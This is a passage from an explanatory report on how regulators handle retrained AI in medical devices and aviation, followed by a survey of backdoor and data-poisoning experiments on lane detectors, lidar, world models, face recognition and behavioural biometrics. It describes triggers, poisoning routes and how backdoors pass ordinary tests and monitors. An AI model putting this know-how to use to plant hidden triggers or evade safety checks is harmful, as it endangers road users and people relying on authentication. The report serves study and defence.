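A maker of medical software in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes to a model along with the model. If the FDA agrees, the maker can later retrain the model within the agreed limits and release it without a new application. Aviation authorities are more cautious: they have concentrated on models whose weights stay fixed in flight, and they expect new safety evidence for every retrained version.

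Two imaginary products show the difference. A hospital network marks possible tumours in chest scans for a radiologist to check, and an aircraft network finds the runway in camera images to help the pilot land. After release, the hospital network performs poorly on scans from a new type of scanner, and the aircraft network performs poorly when snow covers the runway. Both makers collect new images and retrain their networks.

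### The FDA's change control plans

American device makers need a new authorisation when they change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them seek authorisation for such changes in advance. According to AgencyIQ, a service that analyses FDA policy, a plan covers changes that "generally would otherwise require a new marketing submission". Minor changes that don't require a submission don't need a plan.

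The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency issued an earlier final version in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

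For the chest-scan network, the description of modifications might state that the maker will retrain on scans from additional scanner models, while the network's task and the kinds of patient stay the same. The modification protocol would describe how the maker will collect and label the scans, then retrain, test and release the network. It would also set the results a new version must achieve. In the impact assessment, the maker would weigh the benefits and risks. For example, training on scans from new scanners might make the network worse on scans from the old ones, and the maker would have to explain how the protocol guards against that.

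Suppose the protocol reserves 2,000 scans for testing, 400 of them from patients with a tumour. A new version must find at least as many tumours as the authorised version without wrongly marking more healthy scans than it does. The maker trains two candidates.

| Version | Tumours found, of 400 | Healthy scans wrongly marked, of 1,600 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 368 (92%) | 160 (10%) | Baseline |
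| Candidate A | 376 (94%) | 152 (9.5%) | Maker may release it |
| Candidate B | 384 (96%) | 208 (13%) | Fails |

Candidate B finds the most tumours, but it also flags 48 more healthy scans than the authorised version. Some doctors might accept that trade, but the maker cannot under this plan, because it agreed the limits with the FDA before anyone had seen the results. Agreeing limits in advance is a strength of the approach, since a company that chooses its pass marks after testing can usually find some that its model meets.

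Comparing each new version with the one that the FDA originally authorised prevents small losses from accumulating over successive updates. If the protocol instead let each version's tumour detection rate fall one percentage point below its predecessor's, five updates could lower the rate from 92% to 87%, and all five would pass.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. It accepts plans under its three main routes to market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling, the maker's quality system and the changes that still require a new application. For example, the chest-scan maker's plan for new scanners would not cover a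 change that made its network recommend treatment as well.

The guidance is not legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard reminder that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The authorised plan has more force, because the maker can change the device without a new application only if the change follows the plan.

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None uses generative AI or a large language model. Radiology accounts for 76%, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Narrow tasks like these suit a change control plan because the maker and the FDA can agree in advance on what a correct answer is. It would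 be much harder to set pass marks for software that drafts a patient's treatment plan in free text.

The EU AI Act's exception for predetermined changes is similar but requires less detail about the plan. The FDA's approach is narrower than the AI management system that the Netherlands proposed for carmakers, because the FDA examines the tests and limits for one device. Even so, the FDA authorises a method for producing future models without seeing them. It relies on the maker to follow the protocol honestly and to notice when new data differs from what the plan assumed.

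### Frozen models and models that learn in service

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Learned AI finishes training before it enters service and its weights stay frozen while the aircraft operates, whereas learning AI continues to adjust itself in operation.

Suppose an airline had two aircraft, one based in Norway and the other in Spain, with runway networks that learned in flight. After a month the networks would have different weights, and neither would match the one the manufacturer tested. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so the safety argument would have to cover the learning process. It suggests this could require new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024 it gave the work low priority and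 expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

A frozen model can still receive updates. The FAA allows a designer to record data in service, train a new version on the ground and install it in the fleet, but "each new version is subjected to safety assurance". Safety assurance is all the work and evidence that justify judging the risks acceptable. The chest-scan network in the example is also frozen between releases. The two cases differ in how much new evidence each release requires and who has to accept it.

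Freezing a network's weights makes it testable, but it still doesn't fit the way engineers certify aircraft. In conventional avionics, engineers break a requirement for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each component, and trace those to the design. A reviewer can follow the chain in both directions. The FAA explains that learning breaks this chain, because nobody can trace the simple arithmetic done with a network's thousands of weights back to a requirement. Engineers also list the ways a component could fail and work out the consequences of each. The FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

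The FAA and the US space agency NASA have explored another way to organise the argument, called the Overarching Properties. A designer would have to establish three things about a system:

- Intent: the behaviour that the designer has specified is the behaviour that the aircraft needs.
- Correctness: the system does what the designer specified, in all the conditions that the designer can foresee.
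- Innocuity: anything in the system that the specified behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Tests on snowy and clear runways give evidence of correctness. Innocuity is harder to show, and the FAA calls it the largest challenge for AI. The agency was thinking of strange behaviour that a network learns by accident, but a backdoor also violates innocuity because it is behaviour that nobody specified. A backdoor can remain in a network that passes every correctness test.

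### What aviation authorities accept so far

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set the clearest limits, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper, published in March 2024, serves as guidance for manufacturers until formal rules exist. The limits depend on a component's development assurance level, a grade engineers give it based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A, for catastrophic failures, requires the most rigorous work.

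EASA states in the paper which components with learned models it will accept at first. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, such as images in which someone has marked the runway. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not accepted |
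| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

Engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because an independent component backs it up. EASA doesn't allow this for items inside the learned part of a system, so a manufacturer couldn't install two runway networks and claim that each needs less scrutiny because the other backs it up. EASA intends to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

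Under these limits, a runway network might qualify if it gives an alert pilot a second opinion in clear weather, but it would not if it lands the aircraft in fog, because a wrong answer could cause a crash.

The FAA's roadmap has no equivalent table. The agency expects its existing rules to be adequate for frozen models. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable. The FAA settles the details project by project in documents called issue papers, and encourages companies to begin with functions whose failure would have minor consequences. Small drones and experimental aircraft are other ways to gain experience. In 2024 the agency thought that authorities might agree on methods for highly critical frozen systems in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029.

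Aircraft collision avoidance already uses machine learning in a limited way. Older systems chose their advice to pilots with logic that engineers had built around particular scenarios. According to the FAA, the newer ACAS X standards replace that logic with risk models developed through machine learning. This does not mean that authorities have accepted a deep network for collision avoidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) comes closer to that in a research exercise, which applies EASA's approach to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses a neural network for compression.

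EASA's examples of learned functions were also at an early stage. The Swiss company Daedalean worked with EASA on a visual landing system similar to the imaginary runway network, and EASA's concept paper uses it to demonstrate the agency's guidance. Boeing's auto-taxi system, another of the paper's cases, was experimental. Inside Unmanned Systems describes a system that would receive a taxi clearance by radio, read it back to the controller, plan a route and carry it out. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists many other possible uses, including spotting nearby aircraft and finding debris on runways.

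### Rules and standards in preparation

The EU AI Act leaves aviation and cars to their own sectors' rules, which are to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In response to those requirements, which include Article 15 on poisoning, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). Cars have no equivalent proposal yet.

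EASA's notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The notice sets out a general framework but does not yet apply it to each field of aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second notice for that purpose in 2026.

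EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper and invited comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a person present. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both the notice and the third issue as proposals.

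Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. They set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The group's report on information security for AI in aviation is also a draft, with the same target date.

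Researchers have not settled the technical questions either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence. A manufacturer that wants to fly a runway network today has to negotiate with the authority over what evidence to provide, and cannot be sure at the start how much will be enough.

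### The same retraining under both regimes

Both makers in the example now have new weights and want to release them.

| Question | Chest-scan network with an authorised plan | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The maker, within limits that the FDA has authorised | The designer shows that the version is safe, and the aviation authority oversees the case |
| On what evidence? | Results of the tests in the protocol | New evidence about the data, the training, the network and its effect on the aircraft |
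| When can it ship? | When it passes | When the safety evidence for that version is complete |

The chest-scan maker first checks whether the plan covers the change. If its description of modifications includes the new scanner, the maker runs the protocol, records the results and releases the weights, possibly the day the tests finish. If the plan covers only scanners from two named manufacturers and the new one comes from a third, the maker has to apply to the FDA and wait for a decision.

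The runway network's designer starts with the operational design domain, EASA's term for a detailed statement of the conditions that the learned component must handle. If the statement excluded snow, the retraining extends the network's permitted use, and the designer has to revise the statement and the safety assessment. If it included snow, the network never met its specification, and the fault is a safety problem in aircraft already flying.

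In either case the designer needs evidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will work on images it has never seen. EASA calls this learning assurance. New snow images from three Nordic airports might represent Nordic winters well but be poor evidence of how the network will perform on slush in Chicago. The designer would then test the network alone, in its system and in the aircraft.

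All this takes longer than running a protocol, and the FAA acknowledges the delay. Data from service can reveal a weakness quickly, but the need for safety assurance limits how often a designer can release a repair. In the meantime, an operator can forbid pilots to use the network on snowy runways, much as Waymo kept its cars off flooded roads while it worked on new software. The FAA wants future methods for checking revisions to be "sufficient and proportional", which leaves room for lighter checks on small changes. For low-risk functions, aviation could adopt the FDA's idea of having the designer and the authority agree on tests and limits before the first release.

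For a network that only advises, the FDA's approach seems better, because delaying a fix leaves a known fault in service. The approach is harder to justify when an error has worse consequences. A radiologist can disagree with a network that marks a scan badly, and an error affects one patient at a time. An aircraft may carry hundreds of passengers, and its pilot may have only seconds to notice that the guidance is wrong.

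### Poisoned images in each update

Suppose someone at a hospital had poisoned the new scans so that the retrained network misses tumours in any scan with a certain faint mark. As with the poisoned pedestrian detector, the test images don't contain the mark, so the network passes the tests. The maker follows its plan exactly and still releases a network with a hidden backdoor.

A full application might not have stopped it either, since the FDA would have reviewed much the same test results. The greater risk from change control plans is that they make frequent retraining practical, and each new batch of data is another opportunity for poisoning. A maker that retrains every three months takes in eight batches in two years, while one that applies for a single update in that time takes in one.

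A well-written plan could reduce that risk by limiting new data to named suppliers and requiring a record of each scan's source. It could also require the maker to keep the previous version ready, so that hospitals could return to it if someone discovered the backdoor.

With its weights frozen, the runway network doesn't learn in flight, so nobody can poison it by showing it misleading images. Fewer releases also give attackers fewer batches of training data to poison. But freezing preserves whatever the network contained at certification, and aircraft stay in service for decades. A backdoor planted in the original training data or in a downloaded component would remain in every copy until somebody replaced the weights, and perhaps after that.

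In its concept paper, EASA asks manufacturers to identify the risk of poisoning, document how they will reduce it and verify that their measures work. It also acknowledges that no protection has proved effective in every case, and expects the defences of learned systems to become outdated faster than those of ordinary avionics.

EASA mentions STRIP as an example of a check before entry into service. An engineer blends an input with other images and observes how the network's answer changes. The answer normally changes as the blending obscures the original image, but it tends to stay the same if the input contains a backdoor trigger. The check therefore needs an input that contains the trigger, which the manufacturer probably does not have before release. Researchers also designed STRIP for networks that sort inputs into categories, so it would not transfer directly to a network that outputs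 the position of a runway.

EASA's limits on critical functions offer more dependable protection, although EASA set them for a different reason. Assurance levels depend on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, whatever its cause. If engineers have correctly judged that the runway network's worst possible output would cause only a minor problem, a backdoor in the network cannot cause anything worse. Engineers have to consider false outputs as well as missing ones. The pilot can land by other means if the network gives no output, but could be misled if it shows the runway slightly to the left with high confidence.

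An independent monitor could limit the damage further. The FAA is studying runtime assurance, in which separate software checks a system's output and switches to a backup if the output leaves a safe range. For the runway network, the monitor could compare the runway's reported position with satellite navigation and a map. This check would not depend on detecting the trigger or the backdoor, but it would miss small errors within the permitted range. The FAA also asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance.

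## Experiments with hidden triggers in driving and face recognition

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that find lanes, detect cars, forecast traffic and compare faces. In the most successful tests, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and the backdoored models did about as well on ordinary inputs as models without backdoors. Most of these tests measured only the model's output. Few let a backdoored model steer a real vehicle, and the main tests of complete face recognition systems used stored photographs instead of live people.

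### Lane detection

A lane detector marks the edges of the lane in a camera image so that other software can keep the car between them. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in four detectors, each built on a different method. They used TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 training images. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in a particular arrangement near the lane.

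A lane detector returns a set of points, which can be wrong by varying degrees, so Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane. On 50 ordinary images, the backdoored detectors were off by 0.5° to 2.7° on average, about the same as detectors without a backdoor. With the cones added to the same images, the backdoored detectors were off by 18.5° to 25.7° and the others by 0.8° to 3.1°. A car that held a course 24° off would move about four metres sideways for every ten metres it travelled, more than the width of a typical lane. Han and colleagues also report a success rate of about 96%, but their main result tables contain only angles.

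Han and colleagues then tested the detectors outdoors on a self-driving development car from Baidu and on a small unmanned vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This is direct but limited evidence that a planted trigger can make a vehicle crash. They show pictures and videos of the outdoor tests but don't count successes and failures. The detector also relied on one camera, so its output couldn't be checked against a second sensor.

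Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found that earlier attacks had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changed. Their attack, whose trigger could take the form of mud on the road or the lens, succeeded about 25 percentage points more often on average than the methods they compared it with.

Outdoor results can fall well short of simulated ones. For *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), researchers took 100 photographs of cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. The attack worked on 57% of them, a lower rate than in simulation because the detector had not been trained on images from those roads. Adding rain, blur or partial obstruction with software lowered the rate to 45–49%. With only 100 photographs, each of these figures could be off by about ten percentage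 points either way.

### A car that lidar misjudges

A lidar detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object it finds, which the driving software uses to judge the object's position and size. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, planted backdoors in four detectors trained on KITTI, a public driving dataset. Three (VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars) used lidar alone, and the fourth, MVX-Net, combined lidar with a camera. The trigger was a panel on a car's rear window that looked like a "Baby on Board" sign. It made the detector draw a box much too small for the car or, in another version, no box at all.

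Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the detectors on about 500 outdoor recordings, made with real sensors at various distances and angles. The shrinking attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on the lidar-only detectors and 96% of the time on MVX-Net. Without the panel, the lidar-only detectors had a mean average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, of about 90%. Two earlier attacks, designed without considering how real materials reflect laser light, were rebuilt to use a similar panel and succeeded only 34% to 50% of the time on the same three detectors.

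The percentages may be based on far fewer than 500 cases. Many match fractions of 49 (47 out of 49 is 95.9%), which suggests that each came from about fifty triggered scenes. That is still enough to show the trigger usually worked.

The result for MVX-Net matters because makers of driverless cars rely on several sensors to catch each other's errors. The combined network got the car's size wrong even though the camera had an ordinary view of it. A network that merges two sensors can learn from poisoned data to rely on the misleading one. Separate networks for each sensor might have given different results, which other software could have detected, but the experiment did not test this.

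Paper versions of the panel also worked, in 46% to 51% of cases. A backdoor like this might therefore respond to innocent signs in other drivers' windows. The study tested only detection, so it does not show whether a car following the one with the panel would have braked too late.

### A person under an umbrella

A trigger can also be a relation between two things. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. They planted the backdoor in two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, using training photographs from the public MS-COCO collection. One version of the backdoor made the detector label the person a stop sign, and another made it miss the person entirely. Only the labels on the photographs were false, so a contractor hired just to label a company's images could poison its training data.

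On ordinary images, the detectors' average precision fell by at most 0.9 points, from 68.9% to 68.0%, and in one case it rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues then filmed nine videos with a fixed phone camera. In six, they varied the light from indoor lamps to strong sun, the distance from 1 to 17 metres, and the angle through a full circle. Average attack success rates were between 98.8% and 99.7%. In the other three, the umbrella's position changed, and the averages were between 95.4% and 98.0%.

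These rates are probably so high because an umbrella's position above a head changes less with light and viewpoint than a colour or pattern does. The test was also small and did not involve a car. The videos contain 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames a second that is less than five minutes of film, and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

When the umbrella was outside the trigger position, the detectors failed in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average and 11% in the worst case. Most of these errors occurred when the umbrella was close to that position.

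The operator of a car with this backdoor would probably discover it quickly, though perhaps only after it had hurt someone. About 1.5% of the training photographs contained the trigger, so a test set of 5,000 with the same mix would include about 75 examples. On a wet day in a city, the car would encounter people under umbrellas at almost every crossing.

### A rider missing from the forecast

Some newer driving systems use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in VaViM, an open-source world model that takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four. A second network, VaVAM, uses this forecast to plan the car's path.

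As the trigger, Shuai and colleagues inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into recordings from the public nuScenes dataset. The backdoored world model learned to predict a road without the rider. They then counted how often the planned path continued ahead when the car should have slowed, stopped or given way.

| Result when the rider appears | Honest world model | Backdoored world model |
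|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continues unsafely | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both in the same case | 12.5% | 86.2% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored model's predicted images were slightly closer to the real ones than the clean model's, and the paths planned from its forecasts were slightly more accurate.

Nobody had tampered with VaVAM or its training data. It planned a path that made sense only if the road was empty, which it was not. Waymo's school-bus fault was similar in that a planner that worked as intended received a changed prediction. An engineer who inspected only the planner would find nothing wrong in either case.

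When the test included cases where the rider appeared in only some of the four input frames, the combined failure rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. Lookalikes also sometimes triggered the backdoor, with a combined failure rate of 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle. Both rates are about twice the honest model's rate for the yellow rider or higher, so a thorough test with ordinary cyclists might have revealed a problem.

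The evidence comes from one pair of networks and one front camera. An appendix lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the main setting, so a rate of 86% could easily be ten points too high or too low. One figure's caption describes a collision, but Shuai and colleagues measured planned paths and did not test for collisions.

### Which tests involved driving

In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls the vehicle, which changes what the sensors record next. The vehicle may recover from an error or make it worse. In an open-loop test, the model processes recorded data, and its output does not control a vehicle.

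| Models tested | Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Did a model steer a real vehicle? | More than one type of sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lane detectors (2022) | Traffic cones | Direction wrong by 18.5° to 25.7° on average | Yes, in demonstrations | No |
| Four lidar detectors (2025) | Panel on a rear window | Box too small in 90% to 96% of cases | No | Yes, in one model |
| Two object detectors (2025) | Person under an umbrella | Person mislabelled or missed in 95% to 99.7% of frames | No | No |
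| World model and planner (2026) | Delivery rider | Rider erased and path unsafe in 86.2% of cases | No | No |

None of the four studies combined a moving car, several sensors and a measured success rate. The highest success rates come from tests in which the model did not control anything. In a real car, the software follows objects over time, so it might ignore a single bad frame. It might also use the map or an independent safety check to reject an impossible path. But a car that has already turned towards the wrong lane may have little time to recover.

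*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) examines driving decisions more directly. The researchers planted backdoors in five end-to-end driving agents trained on recorded driving and a system of rewards. The trigger was the way several nearby vehicles moved, which an attacker could in principle produce by driving, without leaving any object on the road.

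### Face recognition, from sunglasses to complete systems

Early experiments with face recognition used wearable items as triggers. Chen and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), trained face recognition models to respond to glasses. With real sunglasses, the attack succeeded every time for two of the people tested, although each person was tested with only five photographs. Reading glasses worked less well. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall, and the wrong trigger never activated the backdoor.

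Wenger and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), found no public collection of photographs of many people wearing the same trigger, so they made one. Their volunteers wore sunglasses, stickers, white tape, temporary tattoos, a bandana and earrings. The photographs let researchers test triggers that follow the shape of a real face, instead of patterns added by software.

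Much of this early work used models that choose a name from a fixed list of people. A phone or border system has to handle faces that were not in its training data, so it compares templates instead. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that attacks designed for fixed lists worked in simple classifiers but performed poorly in systems that accept new people. They developed a training method that planted backdoors in such systems more effectively. A dishonest supplier could use this method, but a dishonest photographer could not, because it requires control over the training.

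Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed that poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor, and then tested complete face recognition systems. Each system had a face detector, an alignment step, a liveness check, and a network that computes the face template. They assembled 20 configurations and tested 15 attack scenarios, with a backdoor in one network at a time. Their 4,096 test images showed 256 people, and half of the images were fakes such as printed photographs.

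In the main attack, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice's template, and the system logs the accomplice's name.

To measure success across a whole system, Le Roux and colleagues multiplied three rates:

$$S = D \times L \times M$$

Here $D$ is the detector's score for finding triggered faces, $L$ is the share of the detected faces that pass the liveness check, and $M$ is the share of the remaining pairs that the system wrongly matches. If the detector scores 98%, the liveness check passes 20%, and the system wrongly matches 98% of the remaining pairs, the whole system's success rate is about 19%, even though the backdoor in the template network works almost perfectly.

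| Network containing the backdoor | Highest success rate alone | High success rate in a complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Face detector | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Liveness check | 100% | 82.5% |
| Template network | 100% | 71.3% |

The last two system results come from one combination of networks. The backdoors barely changed ordinary performance. For example, the face detectors without backdoors had average precisions of 97.8% and 99.0%, and the backdoored ones scored between 97.9% and 98.7%.

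The backdoor in the detector succeeded more often than the one in the template network, which seems the more obvious target because it decides whose face matches whose. The detector reported the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment step produced a tilted face. The liveness check and template network had probably never trained on faces like that, and both made mistakes even though nobody had tampered with them. An operator who examines only the template network could therefore miss the more effective backdoor.

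The liveness check still stopped about 80% of faces carrying a small patch as the trigger for a backdoored template network. Another trigger, which researchers had optimised for one network, never survived the earlier steps. Attacks without an accomplice succeeded much less often. When Le Roux and colleagues trained template networks to match a triggered face with many people who had enrolled normally, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

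The need for an accomplice limits where the attack could work. At a passport gate, the trigger would have to be in the official passport photograph. The attack might be easier when people enroll from home for a bank account. The formula counts the liveness check only once, although both the accomplice and the later impostor have to pass it. In the main tests, software added the triggers to the images, and several of the highest rates came from a pattern covering the whole face, which would be harder to wear than a patch.

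Attackers can target the liveness check itself. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes poisoned training images that look unchanged but let certain fakes pass.

### Typing, scrolling and tapping

Behavioural authentication checks whether the person using a phone still behaves like its owner. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues planted backdoors in two kinds of network trained on recordings of 51 people typing, reading text, browsing a photo gallery and tapping. The trigger was a short pattern in the sensor data.

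The attack success rate was 25% to 48%, far below the rates for faces. Even the networks without a backdoor wrongly accepted 16% to 33% of impostors who made no special effort, whereas NIST's limit for biometric login is 1 in 10,000.

Lahrech and colleagues' results point to a noticeable loss in ordinary performance, although the paper concludes that the attack largely preserves it. The backdoored networks accepted ordinary impostors 5 to 9 percentage points more often and legitimate users 3 to 9 points less often. In the gallery task, the trigger gave an attacker no advantage, since the networks accepted triggered impostors less often than ordinary ones (25% against 32% for one network, 30% against 36% for the other).

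Tapping was the most vulnerable task, probably because people's taps are so alike that the networks have little besides the trigger to learn from. Adversarial examples worked better than backdoors in every task, with success rates of 42% to 68% for the stronger of two methods, but they required full access to the trained model. The study shows that researchers can plant a backdoor in this kind of system, but it gives little idea of how well one would work in a commercial product with much lower error rates.

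### Why the harm could be greatest here

A backdoor in a photo-tagging app might label anyone wearing certain sunglasses as the user's cousin. The user would be somewhat annoyed to see the wrong name on a stranger, but could correct the label. The photograph would stay in the album, so a developer could study it later.

At an unattended gate, the same mistake lets the stranger through without anyone checking the match. A driverless car leaves even less time to catch an error. At 40 mph it travels about 18 metres per second, so if its forecast omits a rider for two seconds, it covers about 36 metres without reacting to them.

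An attacker can present the trigger without having access to the system at that moment, because a car has to deal with whatever is on the road and a gate has to examine whoever walks up to it. The cones, window sign, umbrella and delivery rider in the driving experiments would all look normal on a public street. The attacker may not need to be there, and the person in danger could be a delivery rider at work who knows nothing about the backdoor.

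The same trigger could also work in every car or gate that runs the model. A few simultaneous failures in a robotaxi fleet could injure people or block roads that ambulances need. A photo-tagging model may run on even more devices, but a million wrong labels would be mostly a nuisance.

After an accident, investigators would struggle to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary error. The world model without a backdoor also lost the rider in 18.8% of cases, so one missing rider would be weak evidence of a backdoor. If the trigger was the movement of nearby vehicles, the scene might contain no suspicious object. At a face recognition gate, the log would show a successful match, so there may be no sign of an incident.

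Even when investigators know that a model contains a backdoor, they still have to find the trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tested a method for finding worn triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Its first five suggestions included the correct trigger 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple exhaustive search. Investigators would still have to suspect the model before using the method.

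The case that a backdoor could cause severe harm is stronger for driverless cars than for face recognition. A false match at an airport gate lets one person through, and the airport may have other checks. An attacker usually needs to have a phone in hand to unlock it. A backdoor in an aircraft could kill more people in one accident than one in a car, but EASA doesn't yet accept learned components whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Learned models already control driverless cars that carry passengers.

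None of the four main driving studies tested a backdoor against an independent safeguard, such as a separate emergency brake, in a moving car. They show what a compromised model can do but not how often a complete car would crash.

### Easier ways to fool the same systems

Attackers have simpler options than corrupting a model before its release. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that backdoors planted through training data are "far from feasible" when the attacker doesn't know the target system. It instead proposes an attack on an uncorrupted model. An accomplice enrols while wearing a specially designed mask, and other people can later match the enrolled template by wearing the same mask.

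Le Roux and colleagues included this mask in their tests of complete systems. It succeeded about as often as backdoors that used a small patch. The mask was larger and more conspicuous, so the backdoor's main advantage in this comparison was a less noticeable trigger. That advantage may not justify poisoning a supplier's data, especially if nobody is watching the enrolment.

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) adapts Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage effect that uses a reflection to make a figure seem to appear. The attack blends another person's face into what the camera records. In tests with 100 identities, it fooled face matchers, liveness checks and software designed to detect blended faces, with varying success. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data.

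The illusion has not yet fooled a system like those used in phones or at borders. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested faces on screens rather than living people, although they expect the results to carry over. They set the face matchers to allow false match rates of 1% or 5%, at least 100 times NIST's limit for login. They also did not test a camera that measures depth with projected light, as Face ID's does.

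Cars face comparable attacks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe earlier work in which researchers projected images of pedestrians or road signs to deceive driver-assistance systems. Adversarial patches can mislead a camera, and attackers could send false signals to a lidar.

These methods have drawbacks for the attacker. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that deceiving a lidar in this way requires precisely synchronised equipment with a clear view of the sensor. Han and colleagues argue that adversarial patterns look strange and may work on one road but fail on another. Both groups had reason to stress these difficulties because they were presenting backdoors as the more practical threat. Even so, being able to choose an ordinary-looking trigger is a real advantage of backdoors.

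Defenders can also prepare for the easier attacks. A laboratory can buy masks, reproduce the illusion and print adversarial patches, then measure how often they succeed. FIDO's tests with 14 types of fake already follow this approach. A laboratory can't test a backdoor this way if it doesn't know the trigger.

An attacker who wants to get past one gate or disrupt one car will usually do better to attack the unmodified model than to plant a backdoor. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who can reach a supplier, is willing to wait, and wants to affect many cars or gates with one inconspicuous signal. Fewer people fit that description, but they could do more damage.

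### Whether the triggers would work in service

Backdoor attacks are often less successful outside the laboratory, as happened with the photographs of cones on closed roads. But the newer lidar attack usually worked with real sensors and a real panel, so physical conditions alone do not make backdoors harmless.

A modest success rate can also be enough if the attacker can try repeatedly. If a face with the trigger passes a system one time in five, five independent attempts give it a 67% chance of passing at least once. The true chance would probably be lower, because real attempts are not independent and the same face under the same lamp tends to give the same result. A limit on failed attempts, like Face ID's, reduces this risk.

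No public report appears to document a backdoor in a driving or biometric model in commercial service. In all the experiments described here, researchers used their own models or public ones. The lack of known cases suggests that such attacks are rare, or that easier methods have been enough for attackers. It is weaker evidence that no backdoors exist, since they could have gone unnoticed.

An operator with a limited budget should therefore deal with masks, illusions and patches first, since many more people can use them. A company that runs thousands of cars on one model also has reason to check its suppliers and training data before any backdoor is found, because the first confirmed case might involve its whole fleet.

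## What retraining does to a backdoor

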